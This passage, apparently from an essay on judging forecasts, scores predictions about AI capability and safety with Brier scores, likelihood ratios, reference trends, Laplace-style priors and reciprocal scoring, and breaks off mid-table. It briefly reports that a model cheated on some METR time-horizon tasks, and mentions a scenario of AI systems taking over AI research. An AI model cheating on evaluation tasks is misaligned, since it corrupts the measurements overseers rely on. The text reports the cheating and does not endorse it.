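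Dominus tested the assumption on 423,396 forecasts and found that it doesn't hold for the average entry. When the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Across groups of questions sorted by how close the market price was to 50%, the average gap between forecasters and the market varied by 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the strongest 90 entries, it varied by only 0.013. The failure has little effect on the superforecasters' score, which moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179 when their questions were reweighted to match the full pool.

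The adjustment still seems much better than no adjustment. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute ran simulations in which the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.91 with the adjustment, 0.81 with Peer scores and 0.64 with raw Brier scores. However, simulations can only cover the kinds of question selection their designers thought of.

The published index is also hard to compare over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* listed the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions in April 2026. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they hadn't made a new forecast in two years. The average difficulty added back in step 4 had risen by more than a third as new questions settled.

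In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. A record too small to separate two forecasters would also show no significant difference, so this result doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The Institute cautioned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, rightly objected in *Not So Fast* that continuously improving systems were being compared with a fixed human baseline.

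The same systems look less impressive when compared with the market. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price and that none scored significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The market price used here was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen, which makes it harder to beat. An AI system can therefore match the superforecasters without having shown that it adds anything to a publicly available price. Copying the market price was already a successful strategy in 2025, when GPT-4.5's market forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

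A contest in which everyone answers the same questions avoids most of these difficulties. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck may have affected the order at the top, since this was a single season.

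### Comparing a forecaster with herself

When there is nobody else to compare with, Bosse suggests using the forecaster's own expectations. If she says p and is right about p, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Averaging this over her questions gives the score she should have expected, and a judge can subtract it from the score she got. On a single question, the difference is

(p − y)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

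If a forecaster gives the same probability p to a group of events and a share f of them happen, the average difference is (f − p)(1 − 2p). It is zero when f equals p, which is the definition of calibration, and also whenever p is 50%. The formula doesn't include the true probabilities of the individual events or any measure of how well she told them apart.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
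| Actual Brier score | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.2475 | 0.245 |
| Score expected from the forecasts | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.2475 | 0.245 |
| Difference | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B, C and D all score exactly as well as they should have expected, although B and C never distinguished between questions. Bosse concedes that the measure is improper and that anyone can get a perfect difference of zero by always forecasting 50%.

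It is also a weaker test than a calibration curve, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a forecaster makes equally many 80% and 90% forecasts. If the 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time and the 90% forecasts come true 97.5% of the time, the difference is +0.06 in the first group and −0.06 in the second, so she passes.

Bosse used simulations to see what else could be learned from the two scores. Exaggerating the forecasts mainly lowered the score the forecaster should have expected, while adding random noise mainly worsened the score she got. An actual score much worse than the expected one is therefore a sign of overconfidence. When both scores are high, she may be an excellent forecaster with hard questions or a poor one who stays near 50%. When both are low, the questions were probably easy. An oracle might expect 0.085 and get it, but a mediocre forecaster who avoided overconfidence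 could have had the same two scores.

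## Scoring forecasts of AI capability

The annual State of AI Report closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. By the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It reports a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Few commentators on AI check themselves this openly, but the hit rate is hard to interpret because it ignores how likely each event looked beforehand. If the events were independent and common opinion gave them an average chance of 30%, about 21 would be expected to happen, and 33 hits would be three standard deviations above that. If the average was 60%, about 41 would be expected, and 33 hits would be two standard deviations below that.

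### Four surprises among 38 questions

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters stated probabilities. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025.

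Four of the settled questions concerned tests of AI. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

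| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Treating these as yes-or-no forecasts of four independent events would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, which greatly overstates the evidence from the four answers.

One reason is that these percentages aren't proper scores. For a numerical question such as the best MMLU result, they are most naturally read as the probability forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the one that occurred. Someone certain that AI systems would get full marks on every test would have given 100% to a result at least that high and still been wrong, so the measure can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high.

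The four questions also stand out because their outcomes were surprising, so judging the groups on them alone invites the forecaster's dilemma. On climate technology the errors ran the other way. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Here the experts were further off. (They were experts on climate, so this doesn't show that the AI experts were merely optimistic about all technology.)

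Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament. So there is reason to prefer the experts on AI progress, but no reason to prefer either group overall.

Whether either group had skill depends on the reference forecast. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below those of the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, no change and a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that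 they beat the trend rule.

The Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI tests. Combining the questions therefore hides a large difference between subjects, as combining Hamill and Juras's two islands did.

### Forecasting a test score

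The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert forecast a test score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the outcome for 2026 can't be lower than that. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

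This verdict rests on the distance between the median forecast and the outcome. That distance is an improper score for a probability but a reasonable one for a median, because a forecaster minimizes her expected absolute error by reporting the median of her own distribution. It can't show that the experts were overconfident, because outcomes should land above even a calibrated forecaster's median half the time, and judging how much an outcome should surprise her requires the rest of her distribution.

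The test is also very small. According to a reader's comment under the post, it had 15 problems, and each of the four best models had solved one at the time of the survey. An expert who forecast 14% expected about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A system with a 14% chance on each of 15 independent problems would solve five or more about 5% of the time. That is unlikely but not very surprising, especially since the question counts the best result from many models.

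The experts still did better than a no-change forecast. That forecast, one correct answer in 15 or about 7%, missed the 33% by 27 points, while the experts missed by 19. But the same reader noted that the four models had solved three different problems between them. Someone who expected the next model to solve those three would have forecast 20% and missed by 13 points. Under this measure, the experts have positive skill against the simple no-change reference and negative skill against the equally simple 20% reference.

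Forecasters did better in a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the outcomes and finds them mostly accurate, with one clear miss on Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions.

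The last column below gives the median's skill score against a no-change forecast, using absolute errors.

| Test | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 23% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 57% |
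| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 96% |

Of the four forecasts scored in percentages, the Cybench forecast had the largest raw error, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was fairly good. But the SWE-bench Verified forecast was easily the worst of the four when compared with a forecast of no change. The forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise by 16 points, and they rose by 9. They correctly expected a large rise in Cybench scores but underestimated its size.

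That 23% is open to dispute. The survey originally gave 55% as the best SWE-bench score, and its organizers raised this to 71.7% several weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Measured against the original 55%, the same median has a skill of 73%. Recorded outcomes can also be revised. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

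The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. Epoch AI credits the forecasters with two of the three, but the median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, and their log score is also worse. Three questions are too few to establish much either way. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

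The forecasters were less accurate on questions other than test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, so repeating the earlier figure of about 0.4% would have been far more accurate.

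Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Coverage, the share of ranges that did contain it, was:

| RE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | OSWorld | FrontierMath | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 87% | 70% | 86% | 77% | 58% |

Over the five tests, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration for the group. But there were only five outcomes, so the ranges were not 684 independent trials. Coverage on Cybench was 70%, because one surprising result fell outside many people's ranges at once. If the ranges had been independent trials with a true rate of 80%, coverage on each test would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and a figure as low as 70% would be very unusual.

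### Eight percent against sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had disagreed in November 2021 about how AI would perform at the olympiad. People usually remember Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives the original, looser wording. Christiano had put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and added, "Maybe I'll go 8%" on a gold medal. Yudkowsky first said "at least 16%" about an existing challenge to build a gold-medal AI. After noticing that the challenge required an open-source system, he restated his forecast as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

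A forecast of "at least 16%" is compatible with both 17% and 90%, so no scoring rule can be applied to it as stated. Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher figure in advance if he wanted more credit, then said he would treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports OpenAI's July 2025 announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. One reader thought this did not yet meet the terms of the bet. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

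The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano had worked this out beforehand and called it one "bit" of credit, where a bit is a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor, roughly an eighth of a bit.

Separating the two forecasters would take many such questions. Suppose a long series of independent events each had a true probability of 16%, and Yudkowsky always said 16% while Christiano always said 8%. Yudkowsky would gain one bit on about one question in six and lose 0.13 bits on each of the others, for an average gain of 0.05 bits per question. He would need about 87 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in his favor.

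Even Christiano's suggestion that Yudkowsky should get twice the weight may be too strong. One commenter would have changed their relative weight by only about 5%, because neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He described the bet as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate, and moved his suggestion into a footnote.

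The choice of wording also matters. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that early in the conversation, before he looked at actual problems and medal cutoffs, he had said under 4% for the end of 2025. Comparing 4% with Yudkowsky's 16% would give a ratio of 4. Christiano preferred 8% because it was his considered forecast for a precise event, an AI built before the olympiad and able to win gold.

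Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but it isn't clear that he was bold. His 16% was well above the 2.3% chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave, later in 2022, to an AI winning gold by the time one did. But when the prediction market opened, one early trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%. Compared with 40%, both men's forecasts were bold in the wrong direction, and Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.35 worse than the market's. The price was a weak guide to common opinion because it came from a few people betting play money. The superforecasters' figure isn't an ideal reference either, because they gave it months later.

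### Three trends from one set of data

A reference rate for AI capability often comes from extending a trend, and a single data set can supply several such rates. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which METR measures or estimates.

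METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It also gives three estimates of how quickly the horizon of the best models doubles, depending on where the trend starts. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Chance of more than 32 hours |
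|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours | 29% |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 45 hours | 69% |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 124 hours | 97% |

The last column gives a reference rate calculated from each projection. For illustration, the calculation uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one doubling, so the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling between half and twice the projection.

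Suppose a forecaster expects a horizon of 32 hours and gives a 50% chance that it will be longer. Her forecast is 21 points above the reference rate based on the trend since 2019, so she looks like an enthusiast. It is 19 points below the rate based on the trend since 2023 and 47 points below the rate based on the trend since 2024, so by those measures she looks like a sceptic. If the horizon does exceed 32 hours, her Brier score is 0.25 better than that of the slowest trend (since 2019), but 0.15 worse than that of the middle trend (since 2023) and 0.25 worse than that of the fastest (since 2024). If it doesn't, she scores worse than the slowest trend and better than the other two.

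Her standing against another forecaster doesn't depend on the trend, since the reference rate cancels.

A judge needs more than the most recent data to choose between the trends. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast growth since 2024 came from putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of the total. A judge who accepts this would want a reference rate below the fastest trend's, even though that trend fits the latest models best.

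METR's estimates have also moved with its choice of tasks. When it revised the set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new set contains 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Even the slowest trend, extended from the two ends of that interval, gives a range of 12 to 50 hours at the end of 2026, which extends above and below the 32-hour forecast.

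People who agree on a trend may still disagree about the outcome. In June 2026 METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how one counts the tasks on which the model cheated. The three trends imply about 11, 17 and 29 hours for the end of that month, so the lowest figure is close to the slowest trend and the highest is more than nine times the fastest trend's value. If the dispute is still open at the end of the year, the 32-hour question could settle either way, and which of two forecasters scores better would depend on the judge. A question about time horizons therefore needs a rule for counting tasks on which a model cheated before anyone answers it.

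### Measuring "pace" against a scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by "pace", where 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

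The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace if progress is assumed to be linear. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Pace measures how far reality has fallen behind the scenario, but not whether the scenario was a good forecast. Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will rise by 100 and it actually rises by 65, a pace of 65%. If most people had expected a rise of 20, the scenario was closer, with an error of 35 against their 45. If they had expected 40, the scenario was further off, though the pace would be the same. On SWE-bench, the scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a no-change forecast would have missed by only 2.5. The scenario did better on revenue,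 where it missed by about $2 billion, while a forecast that stayed at the end-of-2024 rate of $5.5 billion would have missed by more than $14 billion.

A scenario describes one path without assigning it probabilities, so a proper scoring rule cannot be applied to it. Averaging paces also lets errors cancel. If half the quantities move at 0.5 times the predicted pace and half at 1.5 times, the average is 1, the same as if every prediction had been correct.

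The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors grouped them into categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result. That reason is sensible, but the choice affects their adjusted dates, which they calculate from the pace. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. At 84%, it would begin after 25 months, in spring 2027.

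For time horizons, whether the scenario was ahead of reality or behind it depends on the reference. METR's measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the originally published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is suitable for testing the model and the second for judging the forecast that readers saw.

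In autumn 2025, another grader judged in *Checking in on AI-2027* that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the group's own estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where SWE-bench had done so badly. The rise from 65% therefore reflects both a change in the world and a change in the list of predictions, and not all of it can be read as acceleration.

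They point out a case that the measure handles poorly. The scenario predicted how much AI would speed up software research at AI companies. The authors have since lowered their estimate of how large that speedup already was when the scenario began. This is partly why the measured pace is very low, even though the speedup may have grown quickly during 2025. The pace combines two different mistakes, a later start and slower growth, in one number.

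Despite these problems, pace is useful to the authors for tracking their own story, and they published enough detail for others to redo the grading. It is a much weaker way to compare them with other forecasters than scoring everyone's probabilities on the same questions.

### Many tests of one trend

Large records of AI forecasts often contain less evidence than they seem to, because the outcomes share a cause. When developers train a better model, its scores tend to rise at the same time on mathematics, programming and computer use. Epoch AI notes that results on OSWorld and FrontierMath are strongly correlated with those on the survey's other three tests, and suggests that all five may reflect one underlying capability.

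Suppose progress will be either fast or slow. If it is fast, each of four tests has a 90% chance of reaching some high score, and if it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Once we know the speed of progress, the four results are independent. One forecaster gives fast progress a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. On each test they therefore state

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

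All four tests reach the high score. Multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent gives (0.58/0.26)⁴, or about 25 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster. But the probability each of them gave to all four successes together was

0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.1⁴ = 0.394 and 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.131,

so the correct ratio is 3 to 1. Forty more tests with the same result would leave it at 3, because the forecasters disagree only about whether progress will be fast, and 0.6/0.2 = 3 is all that the answer to that question can be worth.

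The tournament's 65 to 1 ratio shrinks for the same reason. If its four AI questions were one question asked four times, the experts' advantage would be closer to the average ratio for a single question, about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is probably between the two, and nearer 2.8, because all four results surprised the forecasters in the same direction.

The AI Digest survey suggests that the common trend doesn't determine every score, because its forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench in the same year. Forecasting errors also don't have to be as correlated as the scores, because forecasters can see a shared trend and allow for it. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every job by 2030 did slightly worse at forecasting the five tests than those who expected this later, but a difference that size would arise by chance about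 39% of the time.

The same caution applies when several methods give the same forecast. Lifland and colleagues estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They used three methods, which extrapolated METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and the speedup that programmers get from AI. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". But all three use the same model of how computing power and efficiency will grow, and the same person guessed the inputs to each. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing those inputs, though they admit that their existing views may have swayed them without their noticing. If computing power grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early.

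## Scoring forecasts of AI safety failures and catastrophes

Most forecasts of AI capability settle within a few years, because somebody runs the test or publishes the revenue figure. Forecasts about AI safety vary more in how long they take to settle. A question about whether a developer will report a dangerous capability this year settles in months, while one about the first use of AI to create a bioweapon might stay open for decades, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

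### When the developer settles the question

In September 2026 OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. Anyone who forecast these findings can now score the forecasts, but the outcome y records each company's judgment of its own model.

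Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. She expects the developer to announce the capability 70% of the time if the model has it, and 10% of the time if it doesn't, because a cautious company may assign the higher level when it can't be sure. The chance of an announcement is then

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 34%,

and a proper scoring rule rewards her for saying 34%. If she expected the company to announce only 30% of real capabilities, she should say 18%. Two forecasters who agree completely about the model can therefore get different scores because they disagree about the company.

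An unreliable announcement also makes forecasters who disagree about the danger give similar forecasts. Suppose an announcement follows 30% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. Someone who thinks the model is 80% likely to be dangerous should then forecast a 26% chance of an announcement, and someone who thinks it is 20% likely should forecast 14%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 12, so by MacKay's rule of thumb it would take about 25 times as many questions to tell which forecaster is better.

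Safety incidents raise the same problem when companies don't disclose them. If 20% of companies have a serious incident each year and half of those disclose it, a forecaster who correctly gives each company a 20% chance will see incidents reported at only 10% of them. She will look too pessimistic, and a rival who says 10% will beat her by 0.01 on the Brier score.

The question writer can avoid some of this by asking explicitly about the announcement ("Will OpenAI state that...?") and separately about what an outside evaluator will find. The wording should also cover what happens if the company drops or redefines the category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Past announcements can supply a reference rate for future announcements, but not for how often models are dangerous.

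### Building a rate for something that has never happened

When an event has no history, forecasters often construct a rate with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that before any evidence this chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After n years without the event, the probability that it happens in the next year is

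1/(n + 2).

This amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

Suppose a judge wants a reference rate for the first use of AI to create a bioweapon. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 14 years without one and a rate of 1/16, or about 6%. Counting from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives 4 years and a rate of 1/6, or about 17%. If a forecaster says 10% and no attack occurs the next year, her Brier score is 0.006 worse than the lower rate's and 0.018 better than the higher rate's.

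Forecasts from Laplace's rule also depend on the unit of time, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. One who treats it as ten yearly trials finds a chance of 11/21, or 52%. The two forecasts differ because the seismologists unknowingly started from different beliefs. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, while the second gave it only 1/11.

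For an event that hasn't happened in T years, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another t years without it at T/(T + t). The result is the same whether time is measured in days or years, but it depends on the starting date. If the record starts 14 years ago, the chance of the event in the next year is 1/15, or about 7%, and if it starts 4 years ago, the chance is 1/5, or 20%. They warn that their formula, like Laplace's, gives too high a probability of the event when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

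### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to construct a better rate for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and for no more money. He asked how likely AGI was by the end of 2036, using little more than the fact that researchers had been trying since 1956 and hadn't succeeded by the end of 2020.

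Laplace's rule gives 20%. But it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson considered this far too optimistic for an ambitious research project, and a rule that overestimates the chance of success at the start will still overestimate it after 64 failures.

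His solution was to let the user choose the chance of success in the first year, along with the starting date, what counts as a trial and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. If the first-year chance is 1/N and failures lower it at Davidson's preferred rate, the chance of success after n failed years is

1/(N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice of N was 300, which implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years. The table shows the resulting probability of AGI by 2036 for three starting dates.

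| Counting from | First-year chance of 1/2 (Laplace) | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 7% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | 43% | 4.8% |

The starting date hardly matters when the first-year chance is low, because a few decades of failure are then expected. But people can dispute the first-year chance as easily as the starting date. Counting from 1956, a first-year chance of 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9%.

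Davidson based his range on four reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, and its 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Replacing calendar years with researchers' working years raised his central estimate to 8%, and replacing them with computing power raised it to 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

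Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework sympathetically but stresses that the result depends heavily on the choice of reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that the resulting prior is useless.

The commenter is right that nobody can identify the first trial, but I don't think this invalidates the method. A person can choose N by asking how long such projects usually take, without believing that AGI might have arrived in 1957. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes early success very unlikely. After a few decades, these models' estimates of the chance of success in the next trial were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

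A bigger problem is that the method ignores all evidence about how close current systems are to AGI, as Davidson acknowledged. He thought this made its near-term probabilities too high in 2021, when AI systems were plainly far from general. By 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low. A single figure of 8% also doesn't show whether the odds are well supported or a guess, so a judge who uses it as b should report results for 1% and 18% as well.

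### How slowly quiet years add up

Evidence about rare events accumulates slowly, so a dispute over the right rate can last a long time. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance every year and another gives it 10%, a year without the disaster favors the first by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). A year with the disaster favors the second by 10 to 1, which offsets about 24 years without it.

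If the true chance is 1%, the logarithm of the ratio moves toward the first forecaster by an average of

0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.071

per question. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching it takes about 42 independent questions on average. If the true chance is 10%, the second forecaster needs about 21. For rarer disasters the wait is much longer. When the truth is 0.1%, it takes about 445 questions to separate 0.1% from 1%.

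The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a question with nearly these odds. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he doesn't, the superforecasters gain a ratio of 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. If he does, the experts gain 9 to 1. (This question also settles on somebody's judgment, though Bostrom isn't assessing his own product.)

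Asking about 42 companies in one year doesn't solve the problem, because companies use similar methods and face the same attackers. Their outcomes are therefore correlated, like the test scores that all depended on how fast AI was progressing.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored in 2101 only if people have survived, so whoever said 0% gets the best score. This is a version of the forecaster's dilemma in which forecasts are scored only when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who expects payment only if people survive does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. Long delays weaken the incentive even for questions about less severe outcomes, since at 3% interest a prize of $100 due in 2100 is worth about $11 in 2026.

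*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into separate teams, and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median, which can be measured immediately. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, each one's best guess at its median is her own best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the natural one for such forecasters to converge on.

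Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also settle on other answers, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on 0 with no effort, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case nobody gains by changing her answer alone. If all three know that at least one of them always does the serious work, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, then only 500 million remains a stable answer.

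Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can still fail. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, ignore information they think the other team lacks, put in too little effort, or collude. For the second problem, they suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This approach helps more with facts that can be looked up than with differences in judgment.

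Rewarding forecasters for matching other people's forecasts can lead them to leave out their private judgment entirely. Suppose everyone starts from a common estimate of 100,000 deaths, and each person then gets a private hint that is as reliable as that estimate. One forecaster's hint is 140,000, so she believes 120,000. She expects other people's hints to average 120,000 and their honest estimates, halfway between those hints and the common estimate, to average 110,000. To match them, she should report 110,000. If the others make the same adjustment, she should go lower still, and the only stable result is that everyone reports 100,000, whatever their hints. Karger and colleagues' model avoids this because its forecasters have no common starting estimate and also care about the truth for its own sake. With AI risk, a well-known published figure could easily become the common estimate.

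Karger and colleagues' main experiment tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast what ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, would be at the end of the month. The researchers randomly promised some of them prizes for the best Brier scores and others prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They awarded a control group's prizes by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

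| | Error of the middle estimate | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
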